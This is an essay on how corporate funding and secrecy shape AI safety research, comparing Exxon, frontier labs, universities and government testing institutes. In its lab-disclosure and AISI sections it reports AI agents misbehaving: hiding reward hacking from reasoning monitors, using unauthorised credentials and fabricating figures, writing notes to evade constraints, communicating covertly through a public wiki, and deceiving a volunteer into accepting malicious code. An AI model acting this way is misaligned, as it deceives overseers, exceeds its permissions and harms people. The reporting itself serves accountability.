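Exxon's climate research was sound, and the company's own scientists published some of it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16 projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with the observed warming within the margin of error, and 12 did after the team adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels.

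The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts by academics and governments. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and anything below zero is worse than predicting no warming. Projections from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run averaged 72 percent. The forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

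Senior managers knew about this work. One of the projections appeared in a 1982 briefing, marked proprietary and for company use only, that circulated widely among them. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In a 2001 press release, the company complained about a famous graph of past temperatures: "The error bars are huge, yet some prefer to ignore them." In 2013 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

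ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public, and these critics are not neutral. Two of the three authors had given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares, as they disclosed. The team could study only documents that had become public. Exxon's scientists took four of the 16 projections from other people's models and passed them on. None of this affects the comparison with temperature records, which anyone can repeat, and the executives' statements are public. The evidence is weaker on what the executives privately believed, because a manager can read a forecast and honestly doubt it.

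Letting Exxon's scientists publish did not stop the company from misleading the public. Five of the 12 documents that contained projections were peer-reviewed papers, so other climate scientists could read them. But far more people heard from the chief executive than read the journals, and none of the company's scientists had the job of correcting him in public. An AI lab could let its researchers publish anything and still mislead its customers if its advertisements and testimony to legislators contradicted their papers.

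### What frontier labs publish about themselves

Frontier labs lack the conditions that made Bell Labs generous. No regulator guarantees them a return on their research, and customers can move to a competitor within days. A competitor may use a lab's new safety technique to build a better product, or its frank account of a failure to win business. Even so, the labs have published a fair amount that reflects badly on them.

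AI models earn a score for each task during training, and they sometimes get a high score through a shortcut, without really doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can read it and look for such shortcuts. In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the written reasoning itself in one training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

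The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about hacking became 61 percent less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving while its behaviour got worse. In a similar run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

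Other developers can learn a lot from this, and Google deserves credit for publishing it, though the admission carried little commercial risk. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google sells, and the result supports Google's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The passage also appears more than 90 pages into a technical report, where few customers are likely to see it.

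OpenAI's disclosures are more damaging, because they could put off the businesses that buy its agents. In September 2026 it released six reports of its models misbehaving, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will investigate and disclose such cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reports. On 27 occasions during training, a version of OpenAI's Astra model wrote itself notes to disregard its normal constraints and not to be subservient to people. Another model wrote itself notes to "be transparent only if asked". A third failed to find some earnings figures for a county in California, even after using exposed login details without permission, so it made them up.

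The timing is less impressive. OpenAI promised the framework in response to outsiders, who had revealed earlier that month that its agents were using a page on a German wiki as a message board. The company called its previous disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". One of the six reports covers models that invented sources for their answers. Its earliest example dates from October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI published it, though the company may not have noticed it at the time.

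On the other hand, one of the reports describes agents doing much the same thing as on the German wiki, but in OpenAI's internal software store, where no outsider could have found them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also setting up a new process for reporting safety problems within the company. The framework is voluntary, however, so OpenAI can still withhold a case, and readers can't tell how many it has kept secret.

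Anthropic's disclosure of break-ins in its prospectus is weaker evidence of its candour, because a company that goes public has to disclose its risks. A funder judging a lab's candour should give the most weight to bad news that the lab published about a product on sale when no law required it to and no outsider was about to reveal the news.

### What they hold back

Evidence about unpublished research is harder to get, and most of it comes from current and former staff. The online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) collects their accounts and cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors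 or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs.

Six months is a short time in most sciences, but in AI, customers might not learn about a model's fault until after they had stopped using the model.

The accounts from OpenAI conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it published most of its research on threats to human survival. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such threats. They may all be right, since Gao also warned that his freedom might not be typical. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If this is true, readers will get an overly cheerful picture, because they will hear least about the problems nobody can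 solve.

Two researchers at Anthropic described a more open policy. One said in 2023 that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that people were free to publish but had to weigh the value of a paper against the time it would take to write.

A handful of mostly anonymous accounts can't establish how much the labs suppress. The essay concludes that innocent reasons may explain most unpublished safety work. Researchers are busy, some results would help criminals, and others would help build more powerful models. But a lab can give the same reasons for holding back a paper that would merely embarrass it, and outsiders can't check.

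Companies have also been slow to publish information they had promised. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Google had publicly committed to disclosing such information, including at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before its release, but customers were already using it and could not see the results.

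A company can also close a team that produces unwelcome findings. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and disbanded it less than a year later. A former employee recalled in the essay that the team had mostly been free to publish, but that freedom was of little use after the team was disbanded.

### Safety teams with the protections of an agency

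Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that AI labs could give their safety teams some of the protections that American law has given independent agencies. For example, members of the Federal Reserve's board, who help set interest rates, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The Federal Reserve also funds itself with interest on the government securities it owns, so Congress can't punish an unpopular decision by cutting its budget.

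His example is OpenAI in 2024. Its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a warning to the company's leaders and the board. The board could overrule the chief executive, but the chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board. The group's membership rotated every year, and nothing protected its members from removal. The board therefore got its information from people chosen by the person it was supposed to supervise.

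Caputo would require the board to approve appointments to the safety team, protect its members from removal, and set aside funding that does not depend on the company's growth. The team would report directly to the board. Each of these protections can be evaded. A rule against removal, for example, does little for someone whose job ends after a year, and Caputo says less about how long terms should last.

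| Protection | What it would prevent | Who could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Long fixed terms | The chief executive replaces critics at the next yearly rotation | The chief executive, by proposing milder successors when the terms end |
| Removal only for cause | The company dismisses someone over an unwelcome finding | Managers, by reorganising the team or moving its work elsewhere |
| A separate budget | The company cuts the team's money after a bad report | Whoever allocates chips and access to models |
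| Direct reports to the board | Managers soften or stop a warning | The board, by ignoring it, or the shareholders, by replacing the board |

A separate budget would be particularly hard to protect. A team that cost $50 million a year would need an endowment of $1.25 billion at a spending rate of 4 percent. The endowment would have to be held in assets other than the lab's own shares, because a damaging report could lower their value. Money also doesn't guarantee computing power when chips are scarce, and it can't buy access to an unreleased model if a manager refuses. The team's charter would therefore have to reserve a share of the company's computing power and give the team access to every model from the start of training.

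A safety team that relies on the board for protection is only as secure as the board, and events at OpenAI showed that a board's formal powers may be weak in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Within days he had returned and most of the directors had left.

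Anthropic has tried to make its board harder to override. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, gradually gains the power to choose directors. This is stronger protection than a promise from the chief executive. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

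Even a statute may not keep someone in office. Caputo also mentions the Federal Trade Commission, whose members could by law be removed only for cause. President Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025 without claiming cause. A company's internal rules are weaker still, because the people who wrote them can usually rewrite them. A dismissed researcher who wins in court is also more likely to get money than the job back.

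Caputo acknowledges that independent teams would slow decisions and use up resources. They might also hear about problems later than safety teams that work alongside engineers, because engineers are more willing to tell a colleague than an inspector about a problem they only half understand. It would therefore make sense to protect a small group that reviews evidence and reports to the board, while other safety researchers stay in the teams that build the models.

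These protections would help most when bad news isn't reaching the top of a company. They would not have helped much at Exxon, where managers had a projection of the warming by 1982 but the public kept hearing about uncertainty for decades. To inform anyone outside the company, an internal team would also need a charter that lets it send findings to a regulator or publish them without approval from the chief executive or the board. Caputo's proposal does not include such a right, and he thinks the labs would need outside regulation even if they adopted everything in it.

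## University research paid for by industry

Unlike a company's safety team, a professor with tenure has the right to publish a finding without asking her employer. Tenure is a permanent post that a university can usually end only for a serious reason such as misconduct. Doctoral theses are also normally public, and new students continually bring ideas that their supervisors would not have had.

Universities are good at choosing research questions, publishing the answers and withstanding any backlash, but much worse at getting evidence, because they have few of the models, chips and customer records that frontier labs hold. A lab can offer all of these, which gives it some power over the researchers who accept.

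### How company support weakens a university

Tenure protects a professor's salary, but grants usually pay for her students, assistants and equipment. If a company funds those grants and dislikes her findings, it can stop paying for the people who do most of the work. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how Imperial Tobacco used to fund an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law school, but withheld the money after law students helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

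Computing credits are vouchers for a company's cloud computers or models. They probably cost the company less than their face value, and they steer research towards its products. A research group that spends its credits on one lab's model will mostly publish about that model, and the lab's terms of use may forbid the tests the group most needs to run.

Some professors also hold a post at a company. They can use its large computing clusters and strong models, but the company's rules then cover part of their work. According to leaked documents that Abdalla and Abdalla cite, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams about certain topics. An academic who writes a paper with those scientists may have to accept the same review.

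Data can arrive late or incomplete. Academics who joined Social Science One, Facebook's data-sharing programme, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before anyone noticed that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Facebook had left them out on purpose. X, formerly Twitter, later told some researchers to delete all the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

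Students have the least protection because they need papers to get noticed and then a job, which is likely to be at a company. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which found that the share of new AI doctorates from North American universities going to industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The AI Index's count of notable models in 2025 shows a similar dominance by companies.

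### How common the ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto to see who had received money from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from at least one of these companies. When they added company fellowships during graduate school and past jobs, including internships, the figure was 125 of 148, or 84 percent.

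The 84 percent leaves out 119 professors who had published too little about themselves to classify. They probably have fewer ties than the rest, because a single award listed on a web page was enough to count a professor as having a tie, while ruling ties out required a fuller CV. The share among all 267 professors would be 47 percent if none of the 119 had a tie and 91 percent if all of them did. The count also treats an internship 20 years ago the same as a current grant. Even so, among professors who had written about AI ethics or fairness, 32 of the 33 with known histories had some tie.

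*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Nearly 28 percent had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had authors from elsewhere, usually a university. The study counts every company author as a conflict of interest, which is strict, since readers can see an employer's name under the title. Readers can't see past grants or consulting work, which the field's main association did not require authors to declare.

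Company grants are less common than company co-authors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* examined the acknowledgements of about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It found that between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of the papers, while governments and non-profits funded 51 percent. These figures miss any gifts and credits that authors did not acknowledge. Even so, academics in AI probably depend on companies more for colleagues, computing and data than for cash.

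In social media research, editors and reviewers have industry ties too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 34 percent of the academics who edited papers in their sample had such ties, a higher share than among authors. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those papers mentioned the ties. The team estimates that only one paper in five had no industry tie among its authors, editor and reviewers. The estimate is rough because the team used 82 named reviewers to stand in for the anonymous ones. The team may also have missed many ties, since public records showed only 14 percent of the years of company funding that editors listed on their own CVs.

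Declarations of no conflict were also unreliable. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no conflict, 42 percent had a tie that the journal's rules covered.

Policy articles can also omit their authors' ties to companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises an article in which 17 researchers argued that far-reaching AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

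Casper and colleagues disagree with the article's argument, so they had a reason to look for faults in it. They don't show that the ties changed anyone's view, and the article also called for incident reporting and a registry, which companies may not want. But legislators should know when some of the people asking for more evidence before regulation run companies that would have to obey the regulation. Google made a similar point in its own defence when it questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog critical of the company, because Oracle, a Google rival, had funded it.

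### Whether company research covers fewer topics

Counting ties to industry doesn't show how they affect research. Researchers can, however, measure the range of topics studied, which matters for intellectual diversity. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used a program to sort AI papers into several hundred topics by their wording. They compared papers involving companies with all the others, drawing 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group.

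A field is more diverse if its papers are spread evenly over many topics. A common measure of this is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. If four topics each have 25 percent of the papers, H is 2. If one topic has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, H falls to about 1.36. That is equivalent to having only 2.6 equally popular topics, because 2 to the power of 1.36 is about 2.6.

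Klinger and colleagues used this measure and others that also account for how different the topics are. Company research was less diverse by every measure. Companies specialised in areas such as advertising, recommendation systems and the hardware behind deep learning, the method most current AI uses. Papers with no company involvement dealt more often with health, law and ethics.

However, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions in the sample, along with Google and Microsoft. These four universities work with companies a great deal, but the study is descriptive and can't show that the companies made them narrow. The margins of error for single institutions are also wide. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the extra variety elsewhere may have little value if researchers are using old methods only because they lack the computers for new ones.

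Later studies mostly agree. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, examined about 9,250 papers with published code and found that purely academic work was more diverse in all four AI fields studied. Joint academic and company teams chose topics much as company teams did. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that academic work on language processing was more novel than industry's, and that joint teams again resembled industry. *Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)* (2024), which covers research on search engines and related systems, also found more varied topics in universities, but joint papers combined the interests of universities and companies.

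Some evidence favours the companies. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an analysis of AI conference papers in which industrial teams' papers were more likely to be highly cited and disruptive, meaning roughly that later researchers build on them instead of on earlier work. A narrow research programme can produce important results, but the risk is that everyone follows the same one. A joint team may not supply the rival ideas a founder wants. Companies may simply pick academics who already share their interests, but the range of topics would be just as narrow. Grants to less famous universities, which have fewer company partners, might increase the diversity of topics more than another grant to Stanford would.

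### The Facebook election study

The most closely observed partnership between a technology company and universities is Meta's joint study with outside academics of the 2020 US election. It began early that year, when Meta was still called Facebook. Both sides knew that critics would look for signs of company influence, and they invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing and conducted 41 interviews. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix 2023) is an interview with Wagner about what he saw.

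Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from it. One of their leaders, Joshua Tucker of New York University, told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". The academics also had the final say over how to interpret the results and what to write in the papers. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them test whether new Facebook features they invented reduced polarisation.

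The academics never held the raw data. Other researchers have gained access to such data by becoming temporary employees of a platform, but this team refused because of its rule against company pay. Meta's staff ran the analyses while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen. The rule kept the academics financially independent of Meta, but it also made them less independent as researchers because they could not examine the data themselves.

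The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Meta provided virtually all the data they requested. But former employees told Michael Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, and that another team was already using a different kind of it. This may have been a misunderstanding.

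Meta also influenced the order of publication. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with experiments that changed people's feeds or paid them to stay off the platforms. These were the quickest to analyse, but Meta's researchers also expected them to show the smallest effects. When the first four papers came out in July 2023, two years late, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. A broader paper on how information spreads on Facebook was left until later, though its lead author, an assistant professor, needed it for a tenure application.

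The experiments found little effect on polarisation, and removing reshared posts made people less informed about politics. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a change lasting a few weeks may not undo the effects of years on a platform.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Michael Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers, and the journal *Science* objected too. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers appeared, but held it back after the academics protested.

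Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". They could write whatever they liked about the evidence they had, but Meta decided what evidence to give them. Michael Wagner called the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but he described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and didn't think other partnerships should copy it.

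### The case for taking the support

Without Meta, the academics could not have done these experiments, and much other research on frontier AI is also impossible without a company's help. An academic who refuses all such help can still study models that anyone can download, and shared public computing facilities may help her, but she can't examine a lab's unreleased model or its customer logs. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical work on such systems is nearly impossible unless companies grant access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of industry influence, don't want a complete separation between academia and industry either. They declare that two of them belong to a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

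Abdalla and Abdalla also set out the limits of their comparison with tobacco. Most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm, but they don't think that of cigarette makers. It is easier to show that smoking killed someone than that an algorithm damaged a democracy. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions, and there is no similar record for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla chose the comparison partly for its emotional force, because academics who read early drafts were defensive and thought peer review would protect them. Disgust at the tobacco industry is not evidence about Google, so the comparison is more useful as a list of things to check, such as who picks the projects and whether support stops after an unwelcome finding.

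Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that academics need enough capacity to audit industry's models and build alternatives, not any particular share of the research. A university that accepts companies' help to build this capacity can protect itself by negotiating terms before it becomes dependent on them.

### What to refuse and what to demand

Many of the problems in these cases arose from matters that a contract could have settled.

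| Subject | Refuse | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Company approval of the text or conclusions | A fixed period, such as 30 days, for the company to point out trade secrets and personal data; then the university publishes |
| Raw data | Analyses that only company staff can run | Access in a secure room without becoming an employee, or an outside auditor who repeats a sample of the analyses |
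| Available evidence | A duty on academics to guess what to ask for | A full list of relevant datasets and earlier internal studies |
| Changes to the product | Company discretion over what to reveal | A dated record of every change during the study that could affect the result |
| Timing | Company control over which papers come first | The academics set the order, and the company makes no statement about a paper until it is out |
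| Ending the contract | A right to recall data or charge for keeping it | A secure copy that other researchers can use to check published results |
| Students | Company clearance for a thesis | Money and access until the student finishes, even if the company leaves |

The list of earlier studies is particularly important. Meta is now working with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, to give four academic teams data about teenage users. The teams aren't allowed to request the content that these teenagers saw. In Meta's own research, material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for others. Academics can't test whether such content does harm if they can't find out who saw it. The project guarantees publication whatever the result, but the teams still can't study questions that require data they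 don't have.

A frontier lab could mislead researchers in a similar way without meaning to. Suppose it gives a university 100,000 records of jobs done by its coding agent, after removing every job that a customer cancelled. Customers often cancel when something goes wrong, so the remaining records would probably make the agent look more reliable than it is, even if the academics analysed them perfectly and could publish freely. A contract should therefore require the lab to say how it chose the records and how many it left out.

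Companies will resist some of these terms, and a lab can often find another university that asks for less. Several universities could agree on the same minimum terms so that professors don't lose projects because their own university is stricter. The university should also sign the contract itself and promise to pay for a legal defence, because a right to publish is of little use to a professor who has to face a company's lawyers alone, as the Toronto doctor Nancy Olivieri found in her dispute with a drug company in the 1990s.

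### Telling a gift from a purchase

Universities usually account for gifts, which come with no promised results, separately from sponsored research, which has a contract. A company may still be buying something with what the university calls a gift. Imperial Tobacco's support for the Toronto law conference may well have counted as a gift, but the company could withdraw it every year, and did when students caused trouble.

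A better test is what the company could take away after an unwelcome finding. If it has already paid the whole sum and has no say in how the university spends it, it can take away nothing, and the money is close to a true gift. If the company chooses the professor, renews the funding each year and expects to see drafts, it is buying influence even if nobody has written that down. The same is true of oil companies that donate to a university energy centre and expect a seat on its board.

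A lab might give a professor $500,000 a year, with no conditions, to support five doctoral students who each need five years to finish. If the group publishes a damaging result in the second year, the lab can stop paying without breaking any promise, leaving the students without money for their last three years. The professor knows this before she chooses the project. The lab could remove the threat by paying the university $2.5 million at the start, and the university could divide the money among students without asking the lab which topics it prefers.

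Computing credits are harder to turn into a gift because the company still controls the service. A university can ask for cash instead and buy computing wherever it likes. If the company offers only credits, they should last for the whole project, and the company should agree in writing not to close the account over critical tests.

An unconditional gift gives the donor the least control but is the hardest kind of support for outsiders to trace, because it may never appear in a paper. Universities that accept such gifts should publish a register listing the donor, amount and date of each gift and the professors who benefit. The register should include computing credits, valued at list price. Editors could then check an author's declaration in a few minutes, and a company that wanted only to support good research would have little reason to object.

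## National laboratories and Max Planck institutes

A university can protect a professor who publishes an unwelcome finding, but it can rarely pay for the staff and computers needed to examine a frontier model. A government can pay for them without a lab's money. However, the government then becomes a sponsor too, and its power over the findings depends on how it spends the money. The United States created its national laboratories to carry out missions that the government sets, while Germany gives the Max Planck Society long-term funding and lets its scientists choose their research.

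### Laboratories with a mission

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, several of which grew out of the project to build the first atomic bomb. The government owns most of the buildings and machines, and at 16 of the laboratories a university, non-profit or company employs the staff and runs the research under contract. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons, while others run particle accelerators or study batteries.

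Federal purchasing rules require the contractors that run national laboratories to avoid conflicts of interest, disclose their affairs to the agency that funds the laboratory, and not use their position to compete with private firms. In return, the government can show them secret and proprietary data that most contractors never see. These terms would suit AI testing well, because a frontier lab may fear that outside testers will leak its methods or become competitors. A national laboratory has decades of practice at keeping secrets and is not allowed to sell a rival product.

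National laboratories also have knowledge that other testers lack. To find out whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to recognise correct answers, many of which are classified. Anthropic has therefore worked with the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories to test its Claude models on nuclear questions.

Researchers with the same mission can disagree about how to carry it out. The US government opened Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a rival, and the two laboratories still check each other's work on the nuclear stockpile. Laboratory directors can spend around 6 percent of their budgets on ideas from their own staff. But the government sets the main questions for both laboratories, and neither could build a large programme to study whether the country needs the weapons.

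An agency can also withdraw support from scientists whose results conflict with its interests. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the laboratories, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1963 it asked John Gofman to do research at Livermore on the health effects of radiation. By 1970 Gofman and his colleague Arthur Tamplin were arguing that the permitted exposure, if everyone received it, would cause many thousands of extra cancer deaths a year. Tamplin then lost most of his staff, and Gofman later lost his funding. Managers denied punishing them, and many scientists thought their estimates were too high. In 1972 a National Academies committee reached lower estimates but also concluded that the permitted exposure was higher than it needed to be. Congress broke up the commission two years later, partly because promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating it.

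National laboratories have also become customers of the companies they might test. In 2025 Livermore made Claude available to about 10,000 staff, and Los Alamos put an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers. Later that year the Department of Energy signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and about 20 other organisations for the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI.

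A customer has good reasons to want the truth about a product, but a manager who has just moved thousands of scientists onto a model won't welcome a report that it is unreliable, and the scientists may not want to lose it. However, a national laboratory that pays for a model could insist, as a condition of purchase, that its staff be allowed to test the model and publish the results. This is harder to demand of a company that provides the model free.

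### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain and the United States have also set up government bodies specifically to test AI. The British one began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department. It puts its budget at £66 million a year, several times that of the Health Effects Institute, and has more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion.

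The AI Security Institute also has access that ordinary customers can't get. It says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given the institute recent models before release.

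The companies provide access voluntarily. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, has called for a regulator that could compel them to do so (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). Narayan has not ruled out a law.

Even without legal powers, the institute has published results that look bad for the companies it depends on. In late July 2026 it ran 122 tests of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions that nobody had authorised. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off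 some of the companies' safeguards, so the rate for ordinary customers would probably differ.

The institute published the findings within about nine days of the last test. It is encouraging that it did so even though they were embarrassing, since its own experiment had let agents reach real people and systems.

The institute has no power to stop a release when it finds a fault. Its testers recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and they pass such problems to the company to fix. In the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had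 tested both. Anthropic may have fixed the worst problems before the release, but the public cannot tell unless the institute or the company publishes what they found and when.

The government is also selective about what it discloses. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company refused access or the institute tested its model and chose not to write about it, so a company can refuse without embarrassment. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

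Public money does not remove personal ties to the industry either. The institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI and advises the prime minister, its chief scientist has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chair is a technology investor. The institute could hardly find people with the right skills who had never worked in the industry. Other public funders have the same problem. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns when the chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, took a global lobbying job.

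Ministers can also change what the institute studies. When they renamed it in February 2025, they told it to concentrate on security and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government told the UK Parliament that the new remit included a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. These subjects are important, but a researcher who wanted to study whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to poor people would probably have to do so elsewhere.

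### The American testing centre

The US equivalent also began as an AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre conflicting jobs. The centre tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, but it is also the industry's main point of contact in the government and represents the country abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. A finding that an American model is dangerous would help foreign governments argue for the regulation that the centre is supposed to oppose. The Atomic Energy Commission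 had a similar conflict, though it had regulatory power and the centre has none. NIST also joined the Genesis Mission in August (NIST, 2026).

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added another route for testing, in which the centre has only a minor part. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other chosen partners get it, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. Other officials only have to consult the Department of Commerce, which acts through NIST.

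The order rules out a compulsory licence. Just Security, a legal website, notes that the order cites no statute that could support one, so the government would need to find such a law or ask Congress to pass it. The US and British testers therefore both depend on companies' consent, although an American company may find it hard to refuse an administration that has already punished one of its competitors.

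The centre also works with private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that the answer might help someone do harm. This finding reflects badly on AI developers. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so the centre needs a way to check the questions and scores without relying on Scale.

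### What governments keep back

In June 2026, officials told the American centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The centre was expected to keep testing and share its results within the government.

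The pause did not stop the centre from completing an assessment of a Chinese model on 8 July and publishing the main findings in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. When NIST released an earlier evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, it explained that the government's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Each of these reports may be accurate, but if the centre publishes its tests of foreign models and withholds its tests of American ones, readers will learn much more about the faults of foreign products, which gives American companies an advantage.

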